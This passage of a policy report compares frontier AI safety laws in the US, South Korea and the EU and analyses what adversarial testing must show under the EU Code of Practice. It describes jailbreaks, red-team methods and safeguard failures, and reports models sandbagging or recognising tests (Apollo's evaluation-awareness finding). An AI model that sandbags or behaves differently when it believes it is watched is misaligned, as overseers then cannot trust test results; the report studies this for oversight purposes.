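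Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that auditors must be given all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents.

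NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors check companies against the companies' own standards. An audit of this kind is therefore different from red teaming. Auditors can find out whether the promised tests took place and whether the published summary matches the full results. A company whose framework promised weak tests should pass if it ran them.

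Nobody has settled who is qualified to do such audits. California passed two laws on this in September 2026. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits required for compliance with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing. OpenAI supported them and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety rules.

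### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, has applied since 22 January 2026, along with a decree that fills in the details. The Act has separate rules for generative AI, for "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields such as hiring and lending, and for "high-performance" AI. The high-performance category is the closest to the EU's class of models with systemic risk. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives its threshold as at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the same number as operations per second, but that unit measures a computer's speed, and reaching 10^26 operations per second would take about 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips.

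According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, besides meeting the compute threshold, a system must use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. This resembles Hacker and colleagues' reading of EU law and has the same drawback, which is that a company can deny the risk before anyone has tested for it. A model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which was near the frontier in mid-2025, may also no longer count as cutting-edge.

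Under Article 32, operators of high-performance AI must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Article 32 doesn't mention adversarial testing, but a company probably can't assess the risk of misuse without trying to misuse the system. The ministry's safety notice sets out the measures in more detail. A draft that the law firm Baker Botts described before the Act took effect combined the compute threshold with risk criteria and a duty to submit results.

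The ministry can inspect companies and order them to correct or suspend a service. The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government began with a grace period, which it may extend, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Such a fine would have little effect on a foreign AI company, so the power to suspend a service matters far more.

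### Federal access before release

At the federal level, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 drops compute as a criterion. Under the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models count as "covered frontier models".

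Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", who may receive it before the public does. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

A capability test avoids many of the problems with compute thresholds. It could catch a distilled model or a specialist hacking model that took little compute to train, and developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But developers also can't easily predict the result, and outsiders can't judge whether the benchmark is any good. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking.

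| Rule | Who is covered | Testing | Who sees the results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Report red-team results | Federal government | None in the order itself |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Follow own framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | The public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
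| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | As in California | Follow own published framework | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Operators of cutting-edge systems from 10^26 FLOP that pose a significant risk | Assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life | Ministry of Science and ICT | Orders; up to 30 million won for ignoring one |
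| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Models that the NSA director designates for cyber capabilities | Classified government benchmark, with voluntary access | Federal government, which can share assessments with developers | None in the order itself |

### Export controls as a way to stop a release

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models for all users until 1 July.

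OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get it at first. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the export controls now work as a threat to any company that declines to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October Lawfare article by the same author, also calls the system de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also came to much the same conclusion in June.

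Two cases show that the US government can stop or delay a release without a licensing law. They don't show that every new model needs approval, and they reveal little about what evidence a developer would need to get it. A normal licensing system has published criteria and a right of appeal. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but hasn't published it, and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it. A developer may therefore not know whether even an excellent red-team report will affect the government's decision.

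The legal basis is also weak, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the agency in charge has said that potential access is not a release. Officials could in principle have put the models on the list of controlled items, but the category for model parameters was to come from a Biden-era rule that the agency rescinded in May 2025.

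The Center for American Progress accepts that the move against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Congress has several proposals but has passed none. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws. A House draft would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, so a weak federal act could leave large developers with fewer duties than they have now.

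### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Coverage under SB 53 and the RAISE Act depends first on the model's compute and then on the company's revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further and propose that the law cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

The best argument for this is that a company can more easily change how much compute counts towards a model than hide that it is a very large AI developer. A law that covered only products on sale could miss a small model distilled from a much larger one, and perhaps the larger one too if the company kept it in-house. A law that covered the company would apply to both. Many safety measures also concern the organisation and continue across releases, such as protecting parameters from theft, letting staff report problems and monitoring how engineers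 use unreleased models.

The objection is that danger doesn't depend on the size of the company. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study the act draws on, advised against generic developer-level thresholds. Revenue is a particularly poor measure because a well-funded laboratory can spend billions of dollars on research before it sells anything.

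Spending would be a better test than revenue. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. This test would cover a well-funded laboratory, but not a small team that cheaply retrained someone else's open model to help with cyber attacks.

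The case for regulating developers is strong for duties such as security and whistleblowing, but weaker for red teaming, because testers can only attack a particular model or system. Even a law that covers whole companies has to specify which of their models need testing, which again raises the question of thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defends numerical thresholds because they keep duties proportionate, but accepts that they are especially likely to become obsolete.

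### One model under each law

If a company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose language model with 3×10^25 FLOP, the training compute is three times the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and test the model adversarially.

The model is not a frontier model under California's SB 53 because it used less than a third of the compute required. Unless the company has trained another model that does qualify, it isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under the law. The same will be true under the RAISE Act from January. In South Korea, the model falls short of the high-performance threshold, but the company could still have duties under the rules for generative AI, or under those for high-impact AI if it offers the model for screening job applicants. Executive Order 14110 would not have required a report on the model either, but a protein model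 trained on biological sequences with the same compute would have been 300 times over the limit.

The company could cross California's threshold without starting a new model. Adding 8×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to its existing model would bring the total to 1.1×10^26 and make the company a frontier developer. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it still wouldn't need a framework or have to publish test results. If a group with $400 million in revenue then bought it, their combined revenue of $600 million would make it a large developer.

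SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so rapid growth doesn't affect a company's duties until the following year. If the company's sales rose from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, it could release models throughout 2027 without publishing a risk assessment. Neither its revenue nor its compute would matter under Executive Order 14409. If the original model did well enough on the NSA's classified benchmark, it could become a covered frontier model on the same terms as one from OpenAI.

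## What the law requires adversarial testing to show

The EU's AI Act, unlike California's SB 53, makes adversarial testing compulsory. Article 55(1)(a) imposes this duty in a single clause and sets no score a model has to reach.

### The wording of Article 55(1)(a)

The EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" with the aim of "identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

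A protocol is a written test procedure that sets details such as the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring. The Act lists no approved protocols and names no body to approve them. "Standardised" can't refer only to harmonised standards, because Article 55(2) explains how providers can comply before any exist. A workable reading is that another team should be able to repeat the test and get consistent results, which the Code of Practice also requires. For red teaming, a provider can standardise the testers' time, access and scoring, but not the attacks.

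The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, sets the "state of the art" above best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time, so copying competitors may not be enough. But the Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a simple coding quiz is enough to rule out sophisticated hacking if a model can't write a working ten-line program, but not if the model passes the quiz.

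"Conducting and documenting" are separate duties, so a provider with an excellent red team but no usable records would still be in breach. Under the Code, a provider must keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after placing the model on the market.

The reference to systemic risks limits which tests count. Getting a chatbot to swear is a kind of adversarial testing, but it has no bearing on the risk of a large-scale cyber attack. "With a view to" describes an aim, not a result, so a provider doesn't breach the clause just because its testers break the safeguards. It is much more likely to be in breach of the law if it then does nothing, since Article 55(1)(b) separately requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

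### What following the Code gives a provider

Article 55(2) offers three ways to demonstrate compliance.

| Route | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty | Apparently none yet for Article 55 |
| Code of Practice | The provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance | In use |
| Other adequate means | The provider must demonstrate them, and the Commission assesses them | Open to providers that haven't signed |

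Under Article 55(2), only harmonised standards give a company a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume it complies with the Act if it follows them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives no such presumption and states that it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the Code's effect when it describes the presumption as the Code's main attraction.

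Under a presumption of compliance, the regulator in a dispute must treat a provider as compliant unless it can show otherwise. Following the Code gives a provider an accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission could still decide that the provider has not done so.

The difference may matter little from day to day, because the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and it promises them "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". But the Commission can change this enforcement policy more easily than it can change the Act. The benefit also applies chapter by chapter, so a provider that opts out of one chapter has to prove compliance with the corresponding duties in another way.

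Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published, and there is little sign that one is close. The European Commission cited delays in standards when it proposed postponing parts of the Act, but those delays concerned high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. On 2 December 2026, Mätzler wrote that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is the AI Office's view, it measures even companies that rejected the Code against it, although the Act requires them only to meet the Act's own duties.

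### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

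Many of the signatories probably have no model in the systemic-risk class. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. Constantin reported in October 2026, in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, that Meta considers its Muse Wonder model a match for ChatGPT and Claude. If Meta places that model on the EU market and it falls in the systemic-risk class, the company will have to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Meta hadn't said whether it would publish the model's weights, but publishing them wouldn't exempt it from Article 55.

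### From a risk scenario to a release decision

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The evaluator METR (2025) has published an example framework for a hypothetical developer, with placeholder sections for companies to fill in.

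The provider must complete a full risk assessment before release. During development it also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute. These lighter tests don't have to meet the quality requirements in Appendix 3 of the chapter.

The full assessment starts with identifying risks. The provider has to include the four specified risks, including cyber offence, and look for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could come about. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, called this a big change because almost no company except Meta had published such scenarios. Without a scenario, outsiders can't tell whether a company's danger threshold makes sense.

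The provider then analyses each risk. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, for instance from incident databases and expert interviews, and evaluates the model. The evaluations must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The chapter lists red teaming only as one example, alongside benchmarks and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help. The obligation to test adversarially comes instead from Article 55 and from Appendix 3, which requires providers to test their safeguards under attack.

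Next, the provider estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. It may give a range of numbers or just a word such as "moderate". In Campos's example, a company estimates a 1% to 10% chance that someone will use its model to kill more than a thousand people. He doubts that such figures will appear in published summaries, but governments would at least see them.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider compares the results with criteria it has set in its framework. For the four specified risks, these must be measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The provider can add other measures, including risk estimates. It must also leave a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty:

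- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have missed some of its capability
- someone may get around the safeguards or switch them off

The chapter requires this margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure for it.

If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed as planned. It must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards or security measures, and repeat the assessment. Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering a request it should refuse) and further training that removes its refusals. How robust they must be depends on how the provider releases the model. A filter on the provider's own service may work well there, but it offers no protection once people can download the model and run it without the filter.

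In the last step, the provider writes a Model Report explaining in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Because the samples are random, the provider can't submit only conversations in which the model behaved well.

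The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately submit an interim version that justifies the release. A provider can therefore release a model before the AI Office has seen the detailed test results. The provider must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines the justification for release.

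### How good the tests have to be

Appendix 3 requires evaluations in the full assessment to be rigorous, with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. If testers accidentally left a password where the model can read it, a successful break-in doesn't measure hacking skill. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A simulated company network with nobody watching for intruders may make the model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company.

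Testers must make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. They might give it better tools, more computing time or further training. They must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what the people in the misuse scenario could achieve and how customers are likely to use the model. The European Commission cites this requirement as relevant to AI agents. Testing a model only in a chat window would not be enough if customers will let it run programs for hours on its own.

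Linking the tests to scenarios creates a weakness because the provider writes the scenarios and can therefore influence how demanding its own tests must be. If a scenario involves amateur hackers, the provider has to match only amateurs' skill in getting the most out of the model. A scenario about a professional gang requires much stronger testing, although the provider would still have to justify leaving the gang out.

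The testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Any one of three indicative qualifications can show this:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having developed an evaluation method for that risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

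The team also needs enough computing power, staff and engineering support. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a provider could justify a shorter period for a simple test, while a new and complicated test might need longer.

Access to the model must be "adequate". Where appropriate, this includes its internal calculations and its chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering). It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, sometimes called "helpful-only". But the appendix doesn't specify which kinds of access each test needs, and a provider may limit access for security reasons.

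The more a provider's argument depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the provider must test it, including under attack. The provider must also consider whether the safeguard will become less effective. For example, a light test of refusals may be enough for a model that is too weak to help with a serious cyber attack, but a filter needs far more testing if it is the only thing preventing a model from carrying out such an attack.

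### Independent external evaluators

Besides running its own tests, a provider must have qualified external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must know the field, have experience evaluating models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. They must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. The definition doesn't expressly ban payment, but a testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting it.

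External evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and other resources under the same rules as the provider's own team. The provider can't store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission. This makes it harder for the provider to learn which attacks are coming and patch only those.

There are two exceptions. A provider can skip external testing for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. All of the following must be true:

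- the provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous skill, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk
- the provider has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher

Campos uses Anthropic's models to explain the purpose. If the company has shown that Opus, its largest model, is safe and gives the smaller Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them. This avoids repeating expensive tests on weaker models. But a reference model released before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 doesn't need to have gone through the Code's process. It can qualify if the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. External evaluators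 may never have tested the reference model or the model being compared with it.

The other exception applies if the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why no external evaluator took part. The exception is reasonable for a new risk that few people can test for, but it means the chapter doesn't guarantee an outside test of every frontier model before release.

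After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The only exception to this duty is for similarly safe or safer models. The provider can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### A worked example

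Suppose a company wants to release a new model through its own online service. In one of its scenarios, criminals with limited skills use the model to break into the networks of hospitals and small firms and demand a ransom. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The company's framework has three tiers, based on the share of simulated networks the model can take over with its safeguards off. Below 30%, the company considers the risk acceptable. From 30% up to 70%, it will release the model only if it expects no more than 15 additional successful attacks a year. At 70% or more, it won't release the model.

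For the capability test, the company gives the version without safeguards a set of hacking tools and 40 simulated networks. The model takes over 18 of them, or 45%. Better tools raised the scores of the company's models by up to 15 percentage points in earlier tests, so the company adds 15 points as a safety margin. The total of 60% puts the model in the middle tier.

A red team then attacks the version intended for release, which refuses some requests and is protected by output filters and account monitoring. The testers are at least as good at getting around safeguards as the criminals in the scenario. They make ten attempts, each from a new account, and in one they get help with a complete attack before the company closes the account. The company doubles this 10% success rate to 20% because ten attempts are few and attackers will find new methods.

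To estimate the risk, the company also needs two numbers that it can't get from either test. It estimates from incident data and interviews that, each year, 200 criminal groups that couldn't carry out such an attack on their own would try it with the model. Experts judge that the model would succeed half as often against real networks as against simulated ones.

| Input | Best estimate | With safety margin | Evidence |
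|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that would try in a year | 200 | 200 | Incident data and interviews |
| Simulated networks taken over, safeguards off | 45% | 60% | Capability test |
| Success against real networks relative to simulated ones | 50% | 50% | Expert judgement |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 10% | 20% | Red team |
| Additional successful attacks in a year | 4.5 | 12 | The four inputs multiplied together |

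The estimate of 12 attacks is below the limit of 15, so the company considers the risk acceptable. The red team supplied only one of the four inputs, and the same red-team result could support the opposite decision if another input changed. With 500 groups instead of 200, the estimate would be 30 attacks. If real networks were as easy to break into as the simulated ones, the estimate would be 24. If the company published the model's weights, criminals could run the model without the filter or account monitoring and train away its refusals, so the estimate could rise to 60.

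Even if all ten red-team attempts had failed, the company would still need to assume some success rate above zero and defend that figure.

The company can't rely on the exception for similarly safe models because this model is more capable than anything it has released. It hires an outside firm to repeat both tests. If that firm had better tools and took over 24 of the 40 networks, the measured rate would be 60%. Adding the same 15-point margin would put the model at 75%, in the top tier, and the company would have to withhold it regardless of the red-team result. The company could argue that the firm's stronger testing justifies a smaller margin, but it would have to explain this in the report.

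In the Model Report, the company describes the scenario, how it ran and scored both tests, and how much time and access the testers had. It compares the risk with and without safeguards and includes random samples from the tests, along with the outside firm's report if confidentiality rules allow. A useful entry would state that one attempt in ten succeeded, explain why the company assumed two in ten, and show how the decision depends on that assumption, rather than just say "our red team found the safeguards effective".

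The company must also set out when its reasoning would no longer hold. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimate reaches 15 attacks when a quarter of attempts get past the safeguards. If a new jailbreak pushed the rate above that, the company would have to update the report and reassess the risk. The same applies if it gives the model new tools that would materially change its abilities, but it must then finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

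The example is more precise than the Code requires. A company could instead base its decision on rating the probability "unlikely" and the severity "high." That would avoid false precision but make it harder for the AI Office to find the assumption the decision depends on.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The main argument for leaving so much to providers is that methods for testing AI models change quickly. The experts who drafted the chapter were thinking of models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and any list of tests they fixed then would probably be largely saturated by now. They recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, but on that schedule the first would not be due until mid-2027.

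Campos also argues that a rule about goals is harder to game than one about procedures. A provider told to run a particular test can train its model to pass. That helps less if the provider must also show that the overall risk is acceptable, which passing the test doesn't prove. A rule about goals also lets providers switch to a better or cheaper method without waiting for anyone to amend the Code.

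The drawback is that the provider also decides what "acceptable" means. In the example, the company chose a limit of 15 attacks a year. A competitor with a limit of 10 would have had to withhold the same model on the same evidence, while one with a limit of 50 could have released it with much weaker safeguards. The chapter requires each company to justify its limit but gives no maximum to judge that justification against.

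CSET points out that providers must at least set their criteria in advance, so they can't easily relax them when a release is near. But the chapter lets a provider update its framework if it lists the changes and its reasons for them, and it doesn't expressly apply the two-week deadline before release to updates. Campos describes how Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, in the spring before the Code came out. Anthropic explained that it had revised its view of the risk. Campos suspects the company had also found the standard harder to meet than expected.

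The AI Office can challenge a criterion that is too lax, since following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. But it would have to examine each provider's argument in detail, which takes specialists. The drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Code's open wording also needs interpreting, even on less technical points. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how providers should interpret the part about who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

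Outside experts could help check the arguments, but they might not see them. Providers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. A company might report in its summary that a red team tested the safeguards against cyber misuse and that it found the remaining risk acceptable, without revealing whether its limit was 15 attacks a year or 50.

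## What developers and outside testers have reported

Providers send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so the public mostly has to rely on system cards, which developers publish when they release a model to describe its tests. Some developers also publish risk reports, which argue at greater length that the risk from their models is acceptably low. Outside testers add their own results, usually on terms the developer has set.

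### How a developer organises external red teaming

OpenAI described its method in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The company works out which harms a new model might cause and looks for people with relevant knowledge, such as chemists, security researchers or speakers of a particular language. It also decides which version of the model they get. Testers can use an early version with few safeguards to find out what the model can do while there is still time to respond, although later training may change the result. With a nearly finished version, they can check whether the safeguards hold, but the company has less time to fix them.

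The testers' instructions describe the model, the areas to test and how to record a finding, for example by noting the prompt, the output and the severity of the harm. OpenAI's staff compare the findings with company policy and can turn the best examples into a test that they rerun on later versions. When red teamers tried GPT-4o's speech feature, they found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI then built tests and safeguards for this problem.

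The developer makes nearly all of these choices, and they affect what testers find. For example, a team of chemists hired to spend two weeks testing a model for weapons risks will rarely report that it discriminates against job applicants. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that the results describe one version of a model at one moment, and that testers need more expertise as models improve.

Testing has since become more continuous. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began red teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI described the work as ongoing rather than tied to a single launch. Some of the red teaming is now automated. In 2026 Anthropic gave some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

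### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced it had paused some of the work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after internal evaluations showed significant progress in programming and cybersecurity. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for managing severe risks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, a model at this level, such as Astra, can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and closer monitoring of the tools the model uses.

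This test result changed what a developer did before release, but it measured Astra's capability, not whether its safeguards keep that capability away from criminals. OpenAI has published one clear figure on the safeguards, from its own set of cyber jailbreak tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's account of Astra's development. The share of requests that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

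The improvement is smaller than it looks for a determined attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The same calculation gives over 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't predict how many attacks would succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk. But it shows why a regulator would want to know how many attempts each request got, whether the requests resembled attacks used in training, and how much useful help the model gave when it didn't refuse.

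Comparing Astra with its predecessor also leaves out how much an attacker gains from each successful jailbreak. Astra is far better at hacking, so one jailbreak may now help an attacker more than several did before.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 has since succeeded, describes internal and external jailbreak testing and new rounds of automated red teaming. OpenAI also ran regression tests, which repeat old attacks to check that they no longer work. New versions of a model commonly reintroduce vulnerabilities that engineers had already fixed. Regression tests catch these, but they give no information about attacks that nobody has tried yet. According to OpenAI's summary of the safety results, Astra handled difficult requests from real users and human red teamers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones.

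Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, found signs that Astra knew it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. Good behaviour in those samples is weaker evidence of how the model behaves with customers. Forkast also reports that in AISI's simulated environments Astra carried out attacks on the software supply chain, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others install. That fits OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Apollo's finding is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, because some of the evidence for that presumably comes from tests the model could recognise.

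### OpenAI's account of how it follows the Code

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a statement on its practices there. It describes a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices line up with legal requirements such as the Code. The statement is general and contains no test results, but readers can use it to compare the company's practices with the Code's requirements.

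| What the Code requires | What OpenAI describes | What the AI Office would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing systemic risk | The Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, and the Frontier Governance Framework | Which limits applied to a given model, and whether OpenAI set them in advance |
| Tests by independent external evaluators | A Red Teaming Network of outside experts, and work with US and UK government institutes | Who tested each model for each risk, for how long and with what access |
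| A Model Report that justifies the release | Public system cards with major releases | Full results, random samples and the conditions under which the justification would fail |

The company brings members of the Red Teaming Network into its own tests. They are outside experts, but not necessarily independent evaluators in the Code's sense. Some members may meet that standard for some tests, but a list of programmes isn't enough to establish whether they do.

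### Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and has since updated both. They share one underlying model. Fable, the general release, has classifiers that detect dangerous requests, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with some of those limits removed. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours red teaming the models before launch. The company said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of requests.

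Thousands of hours is a serious effort, but less than it may sound. Two thousand hours is roughly a year's work for one person or a week's work for fifty, and an expert with a year to learn the system will find different things from fifty people with a week. The result also doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks, and a criminal who wants help with one attack doesn't need a method that works for everything.

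Anthropic was more candid about capability in its system card, reporting that Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had tested on cyber tasks, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks, because Opus 4.8 answers in its place when Fable's classifiers detect a cyber request.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but judged that it fell short of the threshold for novel ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A regulator would want to see the results for and against that judgment, since the release depended on it.

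*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable because its safeguards kept falling back to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and that even professionals couldn't readily tell which model had answered. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Testers limited to the public service measured the filter and Opus 4.8 instead of Fable. That may be enough for customers, who get the same filtered product, but Article 55 concerns the model itself.

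A safeguard can also fail because it is not switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, or about 400,000 a day, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its February report as a result. Red teaming the classifiers would not have revealed the problem, because red teamers attack filters that are running. Finding it required checking where the company had switched them on.

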